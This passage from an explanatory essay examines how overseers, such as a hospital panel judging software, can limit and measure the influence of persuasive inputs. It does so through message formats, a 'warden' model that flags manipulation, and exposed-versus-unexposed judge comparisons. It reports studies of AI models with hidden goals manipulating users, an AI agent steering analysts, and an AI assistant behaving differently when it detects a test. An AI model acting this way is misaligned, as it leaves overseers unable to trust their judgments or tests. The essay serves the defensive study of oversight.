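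A tighter cap might reduce the AI's persuasiveness further. At 55 words per message and a typical six turns, the restricted AI sent about 330 words, nearly nine times the most that Saunders's table allows. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, each extra factual statement added 0.3 points on average. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points instead of 4.2. The two studies differ, but the gap suggests that the first few claims persuade more than later ones, so a cap may have little effect until it is severe.

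The study also restricted length and speed together, so it can't show whether a limit on length alone would work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to find counterarguments, but an overseer with plenty of time to read a long report has that opportunity. The AI also used a strategy chosen for its success in conversations without a cap. A source that knew about the cap could pick its twelve best claims or switch to another strategy.

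The results also don't separate *b* from θ. Agreement with a policy depends on what people think it would do and how much they care about those effects, and a dozen factual claims could easily change people's beliefs without changing their standards.

The cap lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, as much as it lowered their ratings of the argument's strength. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was fell only about half as much. The cap seems to have reduced information and persuasion together, as one would expect if the information was what persuaded participants.

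Participants also had little idea which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the partner had made things up. This suggests having someone check claims before panel members read them, which a format limit can require.

### What different formats remove

Suppose a supplier writes to the hospital: "Doctors tell us they could never go back. In 1,000 tests our software made only four dangerous errors, all in children's doses, and one grateful mother still writes to us every Christmas." Four formats would turn this into something shorter:

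| Format | What the panel reads | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4 | That all the errors involved children |
| Fixed fields | Tests: 1,000. Dangerous errors: 4. Outside tester: no | Anything without a field, here the children again |
| Verified quotation | "four dangerous errors, all in children's doses", checked against the test log | Anything that no document can confirm |
| Neutral paraphrase | The supplier reports four dangerous errors in 1,000 tests, all in children's doses. It also reports that users like the software | The mother's letters and the doctors' enthusiasm |

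A supplier who can send only a number has the fewest ways to influence the overseer, but the number can still shift the overseer's standard, as the settlement demands did with the American judges. A number is safest when it measures something the panel has already defined, such as errors per 1,000 tests, and riskiest when the supplier uses it to propose a verdict, such as a price or an overall mark.

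Fixed fields preserve more of the facts and also show that nobody outside the company ran the test, which the supplier left out. But whoever writes the fields sets part of the panel's standard. If a form has a field for time saved and none for children's doses, members learn from it what to care about before they open a proposal. Each field also needs a definition, just as the criteria on a sealed sheet do.

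Verifying quotations guards against invented evidence, which readers are poor at spotting, but not against one-sided selection. A supplier with 40 test reports can quote only the three best, and each quotation will pass the check. The panel could reduce this bias by choosing which passages to see, or by letting a competitor add quotations from the same reports.

A neutral paraphrase keeps the argument but removes the original wording, which reduces the number of distinct messages the supplier can get through. If 1,000 versions of a letter would all produce the same summary, the paraphrase has removed about 10 bits of choice, including any wording the supplier had tuned to one member of the panel. Persuasive content and mistakes in reasoning will still survive. Whoever writes the paraphrase also has to read the original, and may carry its slant into the summary.

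All four formats would also have removed whatever the official learned only by meeting benefit claimants.

### A second model that warns the reader

The hospital could instead let the panel read everything and have another AI model point out manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each had four conversations with an AI, about choosing a job candidate, deciding which files a coding assistant could access, choosing a strategy to pitch to a board, and investing in a fund. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as promoting the weaker candidate or the fund with the higher broker's fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

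For half the participants, a "warden" model read the conversation live and sent them private advice when it detected manipulation. It couldn't block or change messages. The AI achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of conversations without the warden and 30.4% with it. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the board pitch task. The 19-point reduction in the hiring task was not statistically significant.

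The warden also interfered with honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

In the investment task, the warden's advice was sometimes itself a value-altering input. Participants had the stated goal of maximising their returns. When a dishonest broker tried to make them care less about expected return, the warden could rightly tell them to stick to it. But when the broker was honest, the warden sometimes encouraged participants who were already inclined to avoid the worst outcome, and treated the broker's focus on expected return as possible manipulation.

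Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations involve a hidden goal. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions in those 100 conversations and spoil about 851 good ones in the other 9,900. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden helps only when nearly one conversation in five is manipulative. If a manipulated decision is at least 25 times as harmful as an overcautious one, the warden is worth having even at 1%. Some of the overcaution was also fairly harmless, because people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered to send the particular file it needed.

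Wachowiak and colleagues then ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with AI models in place of the human users. In the main comparison, the manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% of the time with one. Wardens no more capable than the model they protected did nearly as well (13.5% manipulator success) as wardens that matched the manipulator (10.8%). This result is encouraging for overseers who supervise systems stronger than any helper they trust. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting their effect on a real panel.

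The simulations also tested a limit on what the warden could say. The manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower with full warnings, which explained the suspected manipulation, than with a bare notice of risk. The bare notice gives a faulty warden much less room to influence the user, but it also protects the user much less. A hospital that used a warden would have to treat the warden's advice as another input to the panel and check it with honest cases as well as manipulative ones.

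### Lost reasons and missed errors

The main drawback of a strict format for the hospital is that mistakes go unnoticed. A panel that reads only "4" can't ask why every error involved a child. It also can't notice that the supplier tested the software on easy prescriptions, or that two figures in the full report contradict each other.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 products are faulty, and that an unpersuaded panel catches 40 of them with full reports but only 25 with a short form. The form lets through 15 more faulty products, so it is worth using only if suppliers could use full reports to talk the panel out of more than 15 of the 40 correct refusals, or 37.5%. Suppliers with something to hide might manage that, judging by how often the AI got its way in the warden experiment and in Anthropic's trial. But if most suppliers are honest, the panel misses the 15 extra faulty products and gains very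 little from the form.

Without reasons, the panel also finds it harder to learn. If it refuses a product because one box contains a 6, it can't tell the supplier what to fix, and it has no evidence that could show its own criteria were wrong. A panel that reads only forms for years may get stuck with an outdated standard.

The panel can ask questions to recover some of what the form leaves out. If it asks which patients the four errors involved and the supplier has to choose from a list of age groups, the answer adds only a few bits of information, on a subject the panel picked. Each question adds to the total, so the hospital should set a maximum in advance. It could also have two people without a vote read the full report separately, look only for errors, and enter what they find on the form. If the report persuades one of them to leave out that all four patients were children, the other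 may still record it.

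## Comparing the verdicts of exposed and unexposed judges

A short form may keep a supplier's film from influencing the panel, but it doesn't show the hospital how the film would have affected the verdict. To find out, the hospital can have two groups of judges rule on the same proposal, one that has seen the film and one that hasn't, and compare their verdicts. This doesn't protect the judges who watch the film, but it shows how far their verdicts moved, which helps the hospital decide whether to rely on those verdicts.

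### Two groups from one pool

Suppose a hospital chain has 200 pharmacists qualified to judge prescribing software. It picks 100 of them at random, and only those 100 watch the film about the boy. All 200 read supplier A's test results and then, without talking to one another, vote on whether to approve the software.

Judges have to be assigned to the exposed and unexposed groups at random because people who choose their own exposure often differ in other ways. In Anthropic's trial, for example, the analysts who chose to work without the agent were less experienced. With random assignment, only chance can make one group more experienced or more lenient than the other, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

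Suppose 68 of the 100 exposed pharmacists approve the software, and 50 of the 100 unexposed ones do. The gap is 18 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one random draw to another, is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 5 to 31 points. The film very probably raised approval, but the effect could be small or large.

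The chain should decide before the vote how large a gap it will accept, because afterwards anyone who likes the result can argue that 18 points is tolerable. Suppose it sets the limit at 10 points. If the whole interval lies below 10, the chain keeps the exposed group's verdicts. If the whole interval lies above 10, it uses the unexposed group's verdicts instead. An interval from 5 to 31 includes 10, so the chain would collect more verdicts and, if the purchase would be hard to reverse, postpone it.

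The plan must also specify how often to compare the two groups' verdicts. If the judges' standard never changes, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every month on new verdicts, still has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

### How many judges it takes

The number of judges needed in each group depends on the approval rates *p₁* and *p₂* that the test has to tell apart:

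n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% requires n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judges per group. A shift half that size, from 50% to 55%, requires about 1,560 per group.

Few institutions have enough qualified reviewers to reliably detect a moderate shift in approval. With 20 judges per group, approval would have to rise from 50% to about 88% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one panel of five approves a product unanimously and another rejects it by three to two, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Finding no significant difference between small panels is therefore very weak evidence that their standards haven't moderately changed.

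Having each judge rule on many cases reduces the number of judges needed, but not proportionally, because a lenient judge tends to be lenient every time. If each judge rules on 20 cases and the correlation between one judge's verdicts is 0.1, the required number of verdicts rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,117 verdicts, which 56 judges can supply. That is feasible for a large hospital chain, but the result is an average over 20 products and gives little information about any one of them.

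### Measuring both groups before and after

A random draw can still produce uneven groups. To correct for this, the chain can have everyone judge some similar software before anyone sees the film. Suppose 55% of the group that will watch it approve that software, and 49% of the other group do. Afterwards the figures are 68% and 50%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the unexposed group's change from the exposed group's:

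(68 − 55) − (50 − 49) = 12 points

So 6 of the original 18 points were there before the film. The unexposed group's small rise also matters because it reflects anything that affected everybody, such as a news story about dosing errors.

Because the earlier verdicts add noise, difference-in-differences is more precise than comparing final verdicts alone only if judges' earlier and later verdicts correlate above 0.5. At the correlation of 0.59 that Zhang and colleagues found for repeated marks, it would need about 18% fewer judges.

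If people choose their own exposure, nobody can fully check the difference-in-differences assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the input. For example, pharmacists who volunteer to try an AI assistant may already have been growing more relaxed about such software. The early verdict can also influence the later one, since someone who has refused a product in writing may feel committed to refusing it. Using different but comparable products in the two rounds reduces this problem, though differences between the products remain.

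### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medical trials

The closest large-scale test of this design comes from medicine. In many clinical trials, someone has to judge whether each patient's treatment failed, for example because a wound hasn't healed. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may hope it works. A blinded assessor doesn't know who received it, so they correspond to an unexposed judge.

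*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective. For each trial, the paper calculated the odds of failure with treatment relative to control, according to each kind of assessor, and divided the unblinded result by the blinded one. A ratio below 1 means that unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

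The pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of failure by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically find a cut of about 49% (1 − 0.8 × 0.64). Some of this gap probably comes from a change in θ, since deciding whether a wound has healed well enough requires a threshold, but assessors who hope the treatment works may also see the wound itself differently.

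Blinded and unblinded assessors still agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the trials with data on agreement, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So a hospital can't rely on a high rate of agreement between its two groups, and has to check whether the disagreements tend to go in the same direction. In these trials, unblinded assessors found 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who received the new treatment, and 18% fewer among the others.

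MetaBLIND, a much larger study, found no such bias on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that hadn't. For subjective outcomes, the average ratio across 397 trials was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18. If assessors' hopes had influenced their judgments, one would expect the ratio to fall as outcomes became more subjective, but it didn't.

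Both kinds of assessor judged the same patients in the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials with different patients. Trials that blind their assessors also tend to be better run in other respects, which Moustgaard and colleagues would expect to exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding. But they note that the effect could also be understated, because trials in everyday conditions may blind less often and find smaller benefits, which would offset some of the unblinded assessors' optimism. Mislabelling some trials as blinded or unblinded would also push the ratio towards 1.

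The same split appeared before MetaBLIND. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reported a ratio of 1.01 from four studies that compared different trials, although these studies mixed subjective and objective outcomes. When blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes, the unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits measured by rating scales and by time until an event.

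A modest bias would fit most of these results. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three reviews of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). That ratio lies inside the interval from Hróbjartsson and colleagues and at the edge of MetaBLIND's. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82 before adjusting for other differences and 1.04 after, but the adjusted figure comes from MetaBLIND alone.

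For an overseer, the comparisons within trials are the better guide, because both groups judge the same cases. However, trials that use both kinds of assessor are rare and may not be typical. The assessors in all 21 trials may also have differed in other ways, such as one examining a wound in person while the other saw a photograph. The hospital chain can avoid that problem by giving both groups files that are identical apart from the film.

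### Asking again without arguing

When judges change their verdict after hearing an argument, the argument may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their minds just because someone asked them to reconsider. Comparing them with a neutral arm, a group that reconsiders the case without hearing an argument, separates these two effects.

A June 2026 experiment with AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, illustrates the need for such a comparison. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Each model chose the better answer in 100 pairs, giving 200 verdicts in total. The judges changed two verdicts when given the same question again and none when given a neutral request to reconsider. But they reversed 49% of their verdicts when a challenge argued for the answer they had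 rejected, and 74% when the challenge claimed that outside experts disagreed.

With only two answers to choose from, every reversal in that test had to land on the answer the challenger favoured, so the result does not show that anyone could steer the judges at will. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran another version in which they chose the favoured answer without regard to the judge's first verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but not in any consistent direction. They ended up on the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request, so roughly 9% of verdicts must have moved towards the favoured answer and 11% away from it.

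By contrast, the analysts in Anthropic's trial switched far more often when the agent argued against their stated preference than when it agreed with them, so the agent was steering them and not just prompting them to reconsider.

The lack of net steering is less reassuring if the source knows the first verdict. Suppliers will appeal the panel's refusals but not its approvals. Every reversal then benefits a supplier, so the relevant figure is 49%. A hospital that allows appeals should therefore also reopen some approvals at random.

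The gap also depends on when it is measured. In another test, Dutta and Moharir gave the judges three challenges in a row. The share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10.2% after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after a claim about experts, and 18.6% after an argument from evidence. A hospital that measured the gap only once could have found any of these figures.

Studies of human judges probably need a neutral arm even more than studies of AI models do. The models hardly ever changed their verdicts unprompted, but the marks that Zhang and colleagues collected from researchers were noisy even without anyone arguing for a position.

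### Doctors who decided one case alone

A cheaper design than keeping half the staff unexposed is to occasionally hide the input from everyone, so that each judge supplies both kinds of verdict. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues used this design in an experiment released in October 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often disagree about how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give.

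In the experiment, 228 American critical care doctors decided up to six difficult written cases. Each doctor received one of three types of AI advice, except on one randomly chosen case, which they decided alone. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
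| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types of advice significantly changed the quality of doctors' decisions compared with unaided decisions. The AI still influenced their choices, as doctors chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they saw it, compared with 8.0% when they decided alone. Most of the AI's recommendations were not optimal, so without the quality results, this increase could suggest that the AI had misled the doctors.

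Doctors responded differently to good and poor recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues counted how often doctors chose a treatment one step away from the one recommended, such as slightly less fluid. With good advice, doctors did this 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided doctors on the same kind of case. With poor advice, they did it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided doctors. These two changes differ by about 41 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Poor advice seems to have prompted many doctors to reconsider the case and improve on the recommendation.

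This design also cancels out differences in skill, because the same doctors decided cases with and without the AI. But a doctor who decides the fourth case alone has already seen the AI's advice on three others, and may have been influenced by it.

### The effects of repeated exposure

Influence that carries over from earlier cases is hard to measure. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with it. The paper proposes comparing people with different histories of exposure.

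Suppose the hospital chain introduces an AI assistant that briefs reviewers on each product, and measures approval in month 12:

| Reviewers' history | Approval in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never used the assistant | 50% |
| Used it for the first time in month 12 | 58% |
| Used it throughout | 68% |
| Used it for 11 months, then lost access | 60% |

The immediate effect is the change on first contact, here 58 − 50 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the further change from longer use, here 68 − 58 = 10 points. Together they make up the total effect of 18 points. The difference that remains after people lose access is 60 − 50 = 10 points. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect because of the worry that people lose skills when they rely on algorithms.

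The last of these may be the most useful for oversight. If reviewers only went along with the assistant, their approval rate should return to 50% once it is removed. If the rate stays at 60%, they are applying something they took from the assistant, perhaps a new standard or a lasting belief about such software, to cases it had no part in. Anthropic's trial couldn't test this because it stopped after one task.

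The table also shows that the chain would underestimate the assistant's effect if it hid the assistant from every reviewer on random cases. Reviewers who have used it for months would approve about 60% of products without it, not 50%. The measured gap would be 68 − 60 = 8 points, although the assistant has raised approval by 18. The more it has changed their standard, the smaller its effect appears. This is probably a minor problem in the sepsis experiment, which took doctors a median of 18 minutes, but it would be serious over a year of daily work.

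To avoid this bias, Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. In their simulations, this design removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier, so it needs more people. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is unlikely with a commercial AI assistant that its developer updates every few months.

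### Which group is right

A gap of 18 points shows that the film changed the pharmacists' verdicts, but not whether it improved them. The same gap could have appeared because the film made them more lenient about dangerous doses or because it made them appreciate for the first time what a missed overdose does to a family.

Organisers of deliberative polls use much the same design and usually consider the exposed group's view the better one. They survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing papers, bring them together to discuss policy and hear from opposing experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without taking part.

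In America in One Room, 526 registered American voters met in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 and discussed 47 policy proposals, while 844 others served as controls. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans who took part moved towards each other on many of the most divisive proposals. According to NORC's *America in One Room*, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 13 points, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats by 14. Fishkin and colleagues call the views people hold after such an event "considered judgments", meaning what the public would think if it had time and good information.

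The control group shows only that the weekend changed people's views. The case for calling that change an improvement rests on how the weekend was designed. An advisory committee with differing views checked the briefing papers, each side got a hearing, and participants answered in confidence, so they had little reason to go along with the majority. A supplier's film has none of these features.

Even careful discussion can change people's views for poor reasons. *Deliberative Distortions?* lists three ways this can happen. Group members may converge on one view, become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, or drift towards the opinions of the male, better-educated and richer members. An average change in the group's views could reflect all three as well as real learning.

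The change is harder to interpret when the subject is AI itself. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled study in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about concrete uses. They may have corrected a misconception, or the chosen examples may have made the technology look better than it is. In 2023 Meta, which builds chatbots, helped run a deliberative forum on how chatbots should treat their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compares how participants' and controls' opinions changed, but such comparisons cannot show whether the materials were fair.

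A comparison can be more informative if some cases have known answers, as the sepsis cases did from the expert ratings. The hospital chain could include a few products that it knows are faulty. If exposed pharmacists approve 30% of those and unexposed pharmacists approve 10%, the film has done harm. But this check mostly tests beliefs. If judges disagree about how much weight usefulness deserves, there is no known answer to compare their verdicts with, and any expert asked to settle the dispute will also have been either exposed or unexposed.

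Checking verdicts against known answers can also give a misleading picture of the input's effect. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, 64% of the reversals that could be checked against human preferences replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. But when challenged, the AI judges corrected 54% of their wrong verdicts and overturned only 45% of their right ones. Most reversals were harmful because 68% of the original verdicts had been right, so there were more right verdicts to overturn. The same challenges would have improved the accuracy of a judge that was usually wrong.

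### A design with four arms

The chain can learn more by splitting the input into parts and assigning pharmacists to four groups instead of two. The first group, the neutral arm, receives only the test results and is asked to take a second look. The second also receives any new facts from the supplier's material, such as the overdose the software caught. The third receives the facts and the supplier's argument in a neutral paraphrase. The fourth receives the original. This design quantifies the earlier test of whether a change survives when the same reasons are presented differently.

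| Nothing | Facts only | Neutral argument | Original argument | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 68% | 68% | The facts changed verdicts, and the argument added nothing |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 68% | The reasoning changed verdicts, whatever the wording |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 68% | The wording, images or emotion changed verdicts |
| 50% | 60% | 64% | 68% | Facts account for 10 points, reasoning for 4 and presentation for 4 |
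| 50% | 68% | 68% | 55% | The facts persuaded people, but the presentation put them off |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | The material had no effect, or moved people in opposite directions |

The first pattern is usually the least worrying, provided the facts are true and the supplier hasn't hidden others. But a plain list of facts can change a standard just as the fields on a form can, so someone other than the supplier should choose which facts the second group sees.

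The second pattern doesn't establish that the argument is sound, so someone still has to examine the reasoning. But it does show that the film's music and tears weren't responsible for the verdict.

In the third pattern, the supplier's style alone accounted for 18 points. This looks like the photograph's effect on the juror, but the official who met benefit claimants would have produced the same pattern. Deliberative polls give some reason not to count every effect that facts alone can't produce as manipulation, because much of what deliberation does would then count too. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that separated information from discussion, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

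The last pattern can hide a large influence. If the film makes half of the undecided pharmacists more lenient and half stricter, the average stays at 50%, which is the same loophole as in Kanwal and Tran's cap. Herdağdelen and colleagues avoided it because they knew which option each analyst's agent favoured. A hospital rarely knows that, but it can have pharmacists judge the same several products before and after some of them see the film, then check whether those who saw it changed their verdicts more often.

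None of these patterns fully separates beliefs from standards, so the chain should also ask every pharmacist to score the software for safety and usefulness. If the original argument raises approval while the scores stay the same, the weights pharmacists give the two scores or the pass mark must have changed. If the scores rise as well, the chain can estimate each group's weights by regression, as Zhang and colleagues did.

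Detecting a 10-point step takes about 1,540 judges across the four groups, and detecting a 4-point step, such as the one from 64% to 68%, takes about 8,800, or 2,200 per group. That is too many to justify for a single purchase. But a regulator, or an AI developer with thousands of raters, could use the design to study a type of material that its overseers see regularly, such as an AI agent's explanations of its own work.

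### When the comparison breaks down

An unexposed pharmacist may hear the boy's story from a colleague. If 30% of the unexposed group hear it and it affects them as much as the film would have, the group's approval rate rises from 50% to 55.4%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 12.6, and the chain needs about twice as many judges to detect it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the two kinds of assessor had seen each other's results, for much the same reason. The chain could limit this problem by exposing whole hospitals instead of individuals, but pharmacists in one hospital tend to think alike, so each adds less information.

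The unexposed group also tends to shrink, which makes the comparison less precise even if the total number of judges stays the same. If 180 of the 200 pharmacists already use the AI assistant, an 18-point gap between them and the other 20 has a 95% interval from about −5 to 41. And since those 20 chose not to use the assistant, the gap may reflect the kind of people they are rather than the assistant's effect. The only reliable remedy is to randomly assign some staff to go without the assistant from the day it arrives, which denies them a useful tool for the sake of a measurement.

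Taking turns can reduce that drawback. In a deliberative poll described by J-PAL, a research network, organisers randomly chose whether each group first discussed an airport or the sharing of tax revenue. They surveyed everyone halfway through, when each group could serve as the control for the other's topic, and then the groups switched topics. The hospital chain could show half its pharmacists the case for supplier A and the other half the case for supplier B, survey them, and then swap. Swapping works for a film, but not for an assistant whose influence builds up over months.

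Comparing the two groups cannot reveal a slow change that affects both equally. Suppose that over three years, approval rises from 50% to 65% among unexposed pharmacists and from 52% to 67% among exposed ones, because everybody reads the same news and has grown used to AI at home. The difference-in-differences is zero, although both groups have become much more lenient. To detect this, the chain has to compare its judges with their own past, for example by mixing products from three years ago in with the current ones, disguised well enough that nobody recognises them.

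A source may also behave better during a comparison it knows about. A supplier could send a restrained film to the hospitals taking part and a tearful one to the rest. An AI assistant may respond differently if its instructions or the format of the cases reveal a test. Randomly choosing which ordinary cases to compare, and announcing the choice only afterwards, makes it harder for a source to adjust its behavior for the comparison.

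Having a second panel judge every decision also doubles the judging time. If each panel has five members who spend three hours each on 200 decisions a year, the second panel adds 3,000 hours. Comparing a random tenth of the decisions cuts that to 300 hours, but yields only 100 verdicts per group. With that many verdicts, the gap between the groups can be estimated to within about 13 points either way at best, and somewhat less precisely if the same five people sit on each panel all year.
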